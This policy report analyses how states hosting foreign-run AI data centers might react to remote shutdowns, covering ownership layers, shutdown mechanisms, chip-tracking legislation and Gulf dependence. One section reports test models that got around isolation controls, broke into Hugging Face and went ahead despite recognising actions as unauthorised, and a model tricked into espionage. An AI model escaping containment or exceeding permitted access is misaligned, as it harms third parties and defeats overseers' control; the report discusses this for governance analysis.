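# How Host States Might React When Foreign Suppliers Switch Off AI Computing on Their Territory

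## Who owns, runs and controls AI computing abroad

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, which house specialized chips and the servers, networks, power supply and cooling that the chips need. The chips, servers and networks are usually called *compute*. In 2025, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14 percent were in China, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The remaining compute is spread across the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Europe and elsewhere, and much of it depends on American firms for its chips, its management or the models that run on it.

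Because of that dependence, a company or its home government may be able to stop the computing in a data center in another country without sending anyone there. No known case exactly matches a shutdown of this kind in an emergency, so the evidence on how the host government would react is indirect. Its reaction would depend a good deal on who owned and ran the machines before the shutdown.

The *host state* is the country where the data center stands. The *supplier state* is the home country of the firm that makes, owns or operates the chips, the cloud service or the models. The *operator* is the firm that runs a data center or its cloud service (computing rented out over a network), and it may own neither the building nor the chips. *Remote disabling* means that someone outside the host state stops computing there by withdrawing a model, a cloud service or software, or by stopping the chips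 from working.

### The layers of a data center

The land, building, chips, cloud service and model used for AI computing can each belong to a different party. A site at Narvik in northern Norway is one example. Under the original plan of July 2025, the cloud firm Nscale would design and build the data center and own it equally with the Norwegian company Aker. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, would be a customer, according to its *Introducing Stargate Norway*. OpenAI and Nscale never concluded an agreement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 Nvidia chips there from Nscale, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion at the site. The main foreign user thus changed within a year, before most of the machines had arrived. Norway is now host to chips that one American company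 designed, Nscale rents out, and Microsoft will use or sell access to.

Model developers seldom own the machines they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the compute they depend on and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Joint ownership with builders or outside investors is also common. A developer can therefore withdraw its own model, but it would usually have to ask someone else to stop the machines.

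The host state can also tax the operator of a data center on its soil, inspect the site, insist on local partners and require that certain data stay in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a firm that has sunk capital into a country is easier to regulate and negotiate with than one serving it from another continent. They add that hosting does not give a state control over the models that foreigners train there, and that a model running locally falls behind without updates from its provider.

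### Three arrangements

Three arrangements cover most of the cases that matter for a host's reaction:

- Arrangement A: a foreign firm owns the machines and uses them for its own work.
- Arrangement B: a foreign firm operates the machines for local customers.
- Arrangement C: a local firm or public body owns foreign-made chips.

Under arrangement A, the host might lose very little service when the machines stop. Google, for instance, uses its chips partly for research and partly for products such as search. If one foreign site shut down, Google might be able to serve the same users from another. The host would still lose revenue and standing, and its officials would learn in public that a foreign company can idle a large plant on their territory.

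Arrangement B puts the host's own institutions at risk. One example is the Abu Dhabi government's cloud, listed in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A department of the emirate owns the cloud, the American company Oracle operates it, and an Emirati group supplies the underlying infrastructure. It runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. If Oracle withdrew, government offices could lose the service immediately.

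Arrangement C gives the supplier state the least direct control. French public bodies own and run Adastra2, a small addition to a national supercomputer, without an American operator. It uses 112 chips from the American firm AMD. Anyone abroad who wanted to stop it would need some control over the chips, the software or the models. CNAS concludes that national data centers built to escape American cloud companies leave their owners exposed at another layer. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign" packages Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell to governments increase domestic control over computing and data, but often rearrange the dependence.

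Real sites mix these arrangements. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted in 2025 that, according to early reports, a local firm would get one-fifth of the chips at the large campus planned in Abu Dhabi and American companies would get the rest. It added that the reports did not make clear what role the local firm would have in managing chips it did not own. The customer may also come from a third country. Reuters reported in March 2026 that a Southeast Asian cloud firm had been working with ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Disabling those chips would hurt a Chinese company first, and Malaysia would then have two foreign governments to deal with.

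### How much computing abroad American companies run

The operator's nationality matters because two states can claim authority over the same data center. Under the territorial principle, the host state may regulate what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, the supplier state may regulate its own companies when they act abroad, including a company that operates a data center in the host state.

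*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to measure who owns, runs and controls AI computing abroad. The researchers assembled a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States. In 2024, they looked for projects in 193 countries, asking an AI search tool the same question about each country and searching manually where it returned nothing clear. They found projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. For each project, they recorded 26 variables from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and people checked every entry. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services, but not if it only paid for the project or supplied hardware.

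| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company or body of the host state | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but their projects were much larger and made up nearly half of the total value. Operators from the host state accounted for 11 percent of the value.

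The biggest gap in the data is in the bottom row. The American share of investment could be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. Many of the projects without an identified operator were probably still being planned and had not yet named one, and some of those may never open.

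Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements of 2025. The data use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, although construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. China reports little about its facilities. The standard search question used the phrase "sovereign compute projects", which may have turned up government-backed schemes more readily than ordinary commercial sites. The researchers' starting list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other firms' machines. Equinix therefore has a different kind of control over the computing than a cloud company that manages the software.

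Richardson and colleagues also estimate that American legal reach extends to roughly 76 percent of global compute, or up to 80 percent for AI data centers. The 76 percent is the sum of the 54 percent of capacity they place in the United States and 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The 54 percent comes from Synergy Research Group and covers only the biggest cloud and internet companies. Synergy's newer figure, in TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, is 55 percent, which hardly changes the total. As a rough check on the estimate for AI data centers, the location figures for AI clusters alone give a similar result. Adding the 75 percent in the United States to 56 percent of the 11 percent outside both the United States and China gives about 81 percent. All these numbers describe where American law could claim to apply. Whether a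 claim becomes actual control depends, according to the researchers, on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

Newer figures are consistent with the 48 percent but do not update it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That includes what they own at home, and Epoch does not break ownership down by country. In the CNAS index, which covers 185 government-backed projects up to June 2026, more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. However, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after the index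 first came out in April 2026.

### Emergencies that could prompt a shutdown

Four kinds of emergency could plausibly lead a firm or a supplier state to disable computing abroad. They differ in who is to blame and in how much a shutdown would help, and a host government would probably care about both.

An AI system can act outside its developer's control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned off. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI as its source. OpenAI staff began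 investigating after an alert at the company on 19 July, and on 20 July they linked the alert to the break-in.

OpenAI stopped the tests, reported that it had shut down every workload of that family of models by 23 July, and on 25 July ended all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. It also locked away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These steps all concerned OpenAI's own research systems and models, and its customers kept their service throughout. Its account does not describe the shutdown of a data center in a host state.

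The incident is evidence that this kind of emergency can happen. OpenAI took about a week to notice what its models were doing, and some days more to stop all of them. Staff had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test on 27 June and decided that it did not need to stop. A company that disabled machines abroad in similar circumstances might have little solid evidence to show the host in the first hours.

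Blame would also be disputed. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". They think such language draws attention away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they hold that the models did what they had been told to do. That last claim is hard to square with OpenAI's later account, which describes models that recognised some of their actions as probably unauthorised and went ahead, but the point about human responsibility still holds. A host that lost its computing through a foreign developer's carelessness would have a grievance that it would not have after a blameless accident.

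Theft of a model could also trigger a shutoff. Whoever copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders among the possible thieves. Shutting off a site could interrupt a theft in progress but would not affect copies already taken. It could also amount to an accusation if the suspects worked for the host government or for a local partner close to it.

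Large-scale misuse has already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had tricked its coding model into carrying out most of the work of an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. A firm can often deal with misuse by closing accounts, which need not affect any data center. Governments may take broader measures. Concern about cyberattacks apparently prompted the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026.

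The remaining case is war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence work. These were physical attacks by an enemy of the supplier state, and the hosts were victims too. A remote shutdown in wartime could serve a different purpose, such as denying machines and models to an advancing army, or to the host itself if it changed sides.

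### What counts as the host's reaction

The question is what a host government says and does after a foreign firm or supplier state remotely disables computing on its territory in an emergency. Local companies and public opinion matter to the extent that they influence the government. A refusal to sell the host more chips is a separate matter, because the machines it already has keep running.

A government's words should be considered separately from its actions, since it can protest loudly and change nothing, or keep quiet and start looking for another supplier. Its options also change over time. In the first hours, officials have to find out what has stopped and whether it was an accident or an attack, keep essential services going, and decide whether to let the operator's staff carry on at the site. In the following weeks, they can demand an explanation, negotiate for restoration, open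 an investigation, withhold money or take control of the premises. In later years, they can rewrite contracts, require local ownership or buy from someone else. In 2025, Just Security anticipated some of these moves by a Gulf state that felt cheated by the United States, including freezing payments, turning back to Chinese competitors and even trying to seize the chips.

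## Technical evidence: what can be switched off from another country

Different companies control AI models, cloud accounts, licences and chips, and some are much easier to restore than others, although losing any of them may look the same to users. Model developers and cloud companies can already cut off their own services from abroad. Based on public evidence, remotely stopping an AI chip that a local firm owns and runs itself is still only a proposal.

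Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades 20 measures for monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Measures in the top grade, "currently deployable", have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" measures are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to one. The grades rest on published work, so they would not reflect a capability that a company had built and kept secret. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

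### Withdrawing a model

The developer controls access to the model, though its government may order a cutoff, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Most customers reach a commercial model over a network, so the developer can refuse requests from one customer, one country or the whole world. After a cutoff, the chips that ran the model keep running, and their owner can put another model on them. The developer can restore access about as easily as it removed it, provided it is still allowed to offer the model.

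Refusing requests can take minutes once someone decides to do it. Finding every running copy of a model takes longer, as OpenAI found with its own research models in July 2026. A developer with copies at several cloud companies abroad would have more places to search.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies. A local firm that runs such a model on its own chips would lose only later versions if the developer cut it off. If a developer has installed a closed model on a customer's own machines, the developer can end the contract, but whether the copy stops working depends on how the developer set it up.

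### Suspending a cloud account or region

A cloud company runs its data centers through a *control plane*, the management software that starts and stops machines and assigns them to customers. Staff, who are often in another country, can use it to suspend one account, every account in a country, or a whole *region*, a group of data centers sold as one location. Ansari rates this kind of cut-off as currently deployable and reports that cloud companies already use it widely.

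Cutting off a customer's cloud services stops more than withdrawing a model does. A government department that rents AI chips from a cloud company may also keep its databases and office software there, and it can lose access to all of them at once. Any public body under arrangement B, where a foreign firm operates the machines for local customers, faces this risk.

How quickly a shutdown takes effect depends on what the operator does. A command to stop machines works almost immediately. If the operator instead stops managing them, machines already running may continue for a while, but nobody can start new ones or move work away from a server that fails. In either case, the operator can usually restore the service quickly unless it has deleted the customer's data, which would be much harder to undo.

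An accidental outage at this layer can look like a deliberate shutdown. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions a Microsoft outage that disrupted email, meetings and the company's AI assistant worldwide and sent traders back to phone and fax. Microsoft said it was not a cybersecurity incident. In the first hours of such an outage, a host government would have little evidence of the cause except the company's own statement.

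A supplier state can act here by regulating its own companies. A bill now before the US Congress would target Chinese AI firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Cloud companies could enforce such a rule by closing accounts, without touching a machine. Ansari notes that customers can move to a provider in another jurisdiction, and that closing accounts does not affect machines that customers run on their own premises. This layer of control therefore does not reach Arrangement C, where a local body owns and runs the chips.

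### Ending software licences or updates

A firm that runs its own chips still depends on other companies' software. The chip designer supplies the drivers that let a computer use the chip, and other vendors supply the tools that manage thousands of chips together. Any of these companies can stop issuing updates or decline to renew a licence, and a supplier state may be able to use its export rules to make them do so.

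When a vendor ends software updates, the machines keep working, but security flaws stay open and newer models may eventually need software that the firm cannot get. An expired licence can disrupt operations sooner if the software will not run without a valid one. The host would have to read the contract and test the product to know whether the software would stop. In principle, the vendor can easily reverse these measures by renewing the licence and supplying the missing updates.

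Ansari's 20 measures do not include this ordinary commercial step, so it has no grade. The paper does mention Intel On Demand, a product that uses licences to unlock processor features. This is evidence that a licence can control what installed hardware does, although paying to add a feature is very different from losing a working machine in an emergency.

A supplier could also use updates to restrict a chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, checks at startup that its firmware (the low-level software on the device) has a valid signature. Nvidia could in principle issue firmware that limited what the chip could do. But a firm that manages its own machines normally decides when to install an update, and one hostile update would give customers everywhere a reason to refuse later ones.

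### Disabling the chip itself

Nvidia stated in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. The company has an obvious commercial interest in foreign buyers believing this, and they cannot easily check it. But the technical literature is consistent with the claim. Ansari grades off-switches built into chips as "requires R&D", and remote disablement as "requires R&D" technologically and "speculative" politically.

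Most of the designs Ansari reviews work by withholding permission for a chip to run. In the most detailed one, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. A new cryptographic licence tops it up. If none arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the blocks make the chip unusable. A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

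With designs like these, the speed of a shutdown depends on the length of the licence. A chip with a week's allowance could work for up to a week after the licensor decided to stop it. Shorter licences would give the licensor quicker control, but a fault in the licensing service could then stop every chip that relied on it. The licensor could reverse a shutdown by issuing a new licence, except that in one proposal, if the chip's enclosure detects physical intrusion, it burns tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. A host that took over a site with such chips could lose some of them for good.

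Ansari cites an estimate that this technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so work begun in 2026 would reach wide use between about 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about one version of a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. Fitting it to chips already abroad would mean sending people to the machines, so the host would probably know and could refuse.

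Ansari considers political objections to remote disablement the most important. It would give whoever held the switch a single point of geopolitical leverage, which many states would find unacceptable. Some researchers have suggested that several governments should have to agree before anyone could use the switch, but no one has worked out such a system in detail. A host state would have less to fear if it were one of those governments, but the supplier might then have to wait for the host's consent during an emergency, which would defeat much of the purpose.

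### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to being used than off-switches are, and public debate often confuses the two. A location check is meant to show whether someone has moved a chip to a country where it should not be, but it does not stop the chip from working.

The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after one millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from the server, because the signal travels both ways. A slow answer shows much less about the chip's location, since a busy network also causes delay. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several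 years.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool does something similar. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as software for customers who want to monitor their chips across several sites. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

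These accounts describe a tool for monitoring chips, and none mentions a way to stop them. The pressure on cloud companies to join the monitoring programme appears to be commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that providers in the region must join to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

The tool also has limited precision. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which lies just across a strait. Both countries host large data centers.

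Whether location checks could work on every exported chip is in dispute. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's staff had privately said of the checks, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

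The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the rules, quotes Nvidia as calling software checks "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The trade associations want proof that the checks work at global scale, which neither a prototype nor Foster's recollection of a conversation can provide. The recollection is still decent evidence that Nvidia's engineers see no basic obstacle to locating chips, but it doesn't show whether they could disable them.

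Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a worry among opponents of the rules that foreign governments will come to distrust tracked chips and turn away from American technology. This reaction has not been observed so far, but it is plausible, because a government that learns that a foreign company can locate its chips may well wonder what else the company can do to them.

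Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, which would link location verification to shutdown by disabling any chip whose location nobody could verify. Under such a rule, a broken network connection might disable a chip that had never moved.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Bill Huizenga's office. Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

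By early December 2026 the sponsors had nearly succeeded in attaching the Act to the combined defence bill. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two related bills, and that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a report by Politico, describes this more cautiously as a significant endorsement. The combined bill had still not come out on 4 December, so the final wording could differ from earlier drafts.

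In June, Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered an amendment to the House defence bill on the security of exported chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Commerce could choose among on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, location checks through a known server, and other methods of showing that nobody has diverted the chip.

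The draft does not require, ban or expressly authorise remote disabling. It provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause limits what the Act itself orders Commerce to do, and another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The draft also lets Commerce add "enhanced" mechanisms later, after a study that must cover ways to prevent unauthorised use, but lawyers could argue about how far that power goes.

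An earlier version of the Act may have protected buyers more. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibited features able to disable a chip without due process. The June text has no such prohibition, so a host government that wanted a guarantee would have to look for it elsewhere.

The bill's reporting requirement also became looser between March and June. The text that the House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required Commerce's final rule to oblige companies to report chips that failed a check. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that duty.

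Attestation depends on an American company keeping continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, so it suits sites that American cloud companies run. A local firm in the host state with its own chips would be more likely to face audits or electronic checks, and might therefore encounter more American enforcement than the foreign companies operating there.

Foster wants to control whether chips run, as well as track where they are. In 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* described a plan with two parts, one to track chips and another to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America reports that Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The extent of that control would depend largely on whether a government could withdraw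 the licence of a chip that was still in its approved location.

### A site of 50,000 chips

A hypothetical site shows how much the choice of layer matters. It has 50,000 chips in a building that a local company owns. American cloud firms use 40,000 of the chips. They use 28,000 for their own work or for customers abroad, and 12,000 to serve a ministry, a group of hospitals and a bank in the host state. One American developer's model, which both the ministry and the hospitals use, runs on 10,000 of the cloud firms' chips. A local firm owns and runs the site's remaining 10,000 chips and uses a freely downloaded model to provide tutoring for schools and computing for universities.

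| Action from abroad | Chips affected | Share of site | Local services that could stop | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withdraws its model | 10,000, until the cloud firms reuse them | 20% | Ministry and hospital tools built on the model | Yes |
| Cloud firms close local accounts | 12,000 | 24% | Everything the ministry, hospitals and bank run there | Yes |
| Cloud firms suspend the whole region | 40,000 | 80% | The same | Yes |
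| Vendors end updates for the local firm | None at first | 0% | None at first; tutoring and university work may suffer later | Yes |
| Vendors end the local firm's licences | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20% | Tutoring and university work | Depends on the software |
| Someone disables every chip | 50,000 | 100% | All of the above | Proposed only |

The share of chips stopped is a poor measure of the harm. Suspending the whole region stops more than three times as many chips as closing the local accounts, but local users lose the same services in both cases. The 28,000 chips that don't serve local accounts matter to the host mainly for revenue and reputation. To contain an emergency in their own systems, the cloud firms might be able to stop only those 28,000 and leave the ministry and the hospitals running.

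The local firm could not fully take over, even if the schools and universities gave up all their chips, because it has only 10,000 and the ministry, hospitals and bank were using 12,000. These customers would also need software that worked on the new machines and copies of their data that they could reach without the cloud firms. Hosts that had prepared for this could restore their most urgent services first, while others might wait for weeks.

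### What the host keeps

A remote shutdown leaves the building, the power supply and the machines in place. The host's police can control who enters the site and what leaves it. American staff, auditors and repair crews need the host's permission to be there, so the on-site audits in the Chip Security Act would depend on the host's cooperation.

A government that took over the example site would have 40,000 chips but might not be able to run a hospital system on any of them, because the operator would still have the control plane, the passwords and often the keys to encrypted data. The government could, however, keep the owner from getting the chips back, which would put a large sum at stake.

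The host can get some information of its own from electricity use. Ansari notes that data centers already meter their electricity and that the readings roughly indicate how much computing is happening. If most of the cloud firms' chips in the example stopped, the local utility would see demand fall sharply. Withdrawing one model would cause a smaller drop, which might not last. The readings could not show why the machines had stopped, but officials could use them to check part of what the company told them.

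The host can also cut the power itself, and no one abroad can override that. In some emergencies the supplier might want the host to do so. A company might fear that its remote commands had missed a running copy of a dangerous model, as OpenAI's first shutdown did in July 2026. It could then ask the host government, whose ministry and hospitals it had just cut off, to shut down power to the building and confirm that it was off.

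## What the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have agreed to and depend on

None of the three hosts has publicly agreed that a foreign company or government may switch off computing on its territory in an emergency. Each has accepted something close to this, such as American operators, American inspections or cloud contracts with suspension clauses. The UAE has accepted the most, and its arrangements are the best documented. Malaysia appears to have promised the least about how its data centers run, though it is also the host with the least evidence available.

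### The UAE: an Emirati campus with American operators

The largest project in the three countries is a campus in Abu Dhabi planned to draw 5 gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an AI company that the UAE's leadership effectively controls, is building it. American companies will operate the data centers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and only large US cloud companies and approved providers may use the compute.

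The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, finds that G42 reportedly owns and pays for the site, while OpenAI, Oracle and others will probably run the models, software and cloud services. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the first 500 megawatts are due in 2026, and the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May.

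G42 is the local firm that would reportedly get one-fifth of the chips. Chavez describes a preliminary agreement, known from press reports, that would give it 100,000 of the 500,000 top Nvidia chips the UAE could import each year. In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 far fewer, the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of compute takes roughly 500,000 chips, so G42's 35,000 would fill about 70 megawatts, or a seventh of the first 500 megawatts.

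Washington loosened these controls on 10 July 2026. Under the new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
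- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027.

The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply for approval again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule does not define this phrase. The definition could matter a great deal in an emergency. If G42 moved its legal home to the United States, American regulators could give orders directly to the firm that owns the UAE's machines, and a site under Arrangement C (a local body owning foreign-made chips) would lose much of its legal protection from them. If G42 let the deadline pass without a new approval, it would need licences for further chips, but its existing chips would keep running.

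By contrast, the approval for government agencies allows ministries and the armed forces to own and run advanced chips outside any American cloud company's control plane.

### What the UAE accepted in return

The most detailed security arrangement covers only Microsoft and G42. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat, and the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between companies, although both governments had a say in it. Neither company has released the text. Chavez pieces together its main terms from public reporting: compliance with US export law, customer checks to exclude Chinese entities, a joint compliance committee meant to meet every quarter, financial penalties, and arbitration in London. The arbitration clause gives Microsoft a venue outside the UAE's courts, but it is unclear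 whether G42 could use the clause to challenge a sudden loss of service.

This agreement appears to cover only the cloud that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement and relied on a looser framework between the UAE and US governments. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) requires the campus to meet "robust US security standards", a phrase that leaves almost all the details undecided.

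G42 has also volunteered to be monitored. It is piloting a system that uses cryptography to track every workload on its clusters and lets American partners check in real time who is using the chips. In an emergency, such a system could provide good evidence of whether the chips had been misused, which either Washington or the UAE could use to support its case.

The newest commitment, the San Francisco Declaration, is broader and vaguer. The UAE signed it on 15 November 2026 with the United States and eight other partners. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and five proposed working groups, including one on resilience. Such a group could be a natural place to agree on who calls whom before a shutdown, but there is no sign yet that anyone has proposed that.

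### What the UAE could fall back on

An American withdrawal would leave the UAE with some Chinese alternatives. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers and telecom networks in the Gulf for nearly a decade, and that infrastructure still runs, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Open models would help if one American developer withdrew a model. Chinese developers publish capable ones that anyone can download, and the UAE has its own, including the Falcon series from an Abu Dhabi research institute.

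G42, the firm best placed to run a replacement if the UAE's AI computing were switched off, removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies to win American trust. It therefore gave up some of the equipment and business ties that would have helped it. Besides Nvidia, its listed partners include AMD and Cerebras, which are also American. Buying from them would protect the UAE against problems at Nvidia, but not against an order from the US government.

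Emirati officials present this dependence as a choice. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, has said, "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who oversees the economic framework with the United States, told the US commerce secretary in June 2026 that the UAE was exceeding its commitments, according to the UAE Embassy (2026). An article on UAE Perspectives likens the AI safeguards to those on American weapons and civil nuclear technology.

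These statements were aimed at an American audience while the UAE was seeking chips, so they are weak evidence of what the same officials would say after losing the chips. But they make a public break more embarrassing for the government, which might complain quietly instead. The UAE could also withhold investment in the United States. It promised to build or finance data centers there at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, and it reaffirmed the matching investments in July 2026.

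### What failed when drones hit Gulf data centers

The Iranian strikes of 1 March 2026 on Amazon's facilities in the UAE and Bahrain are the nearest thing to a test of how much the Gulf depends on foreign-run computing. Ordinary users soon felt the effects, as the ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat, the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay and the trading app Sarwa failed or slowed down. Four large banks reported interruptions: Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank.

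It is uncertain how many of the bank outages the strikes caused. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) could not establish a link. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming Amazon, although an unnamed source told Reuters that Amazon's outage had affected financial institutions that rely on it. Even though the physical cause was visible, outsiders could not trace which services had failed because of it.

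Recovery depended on whether a customer could move its services elsewhere. EnterpriseAM, a business news service and Amazon customer, reported that Careem, Talabat and the others came back online as services moved to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. It moved its own website the same way and restored missing data by hand from local copies. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down at that point. Rules that require certain data to stay in the country would prevent a move abroad. Banks and government offices are the most likely to face such rules, so the most important services may also be the hardest to restore.

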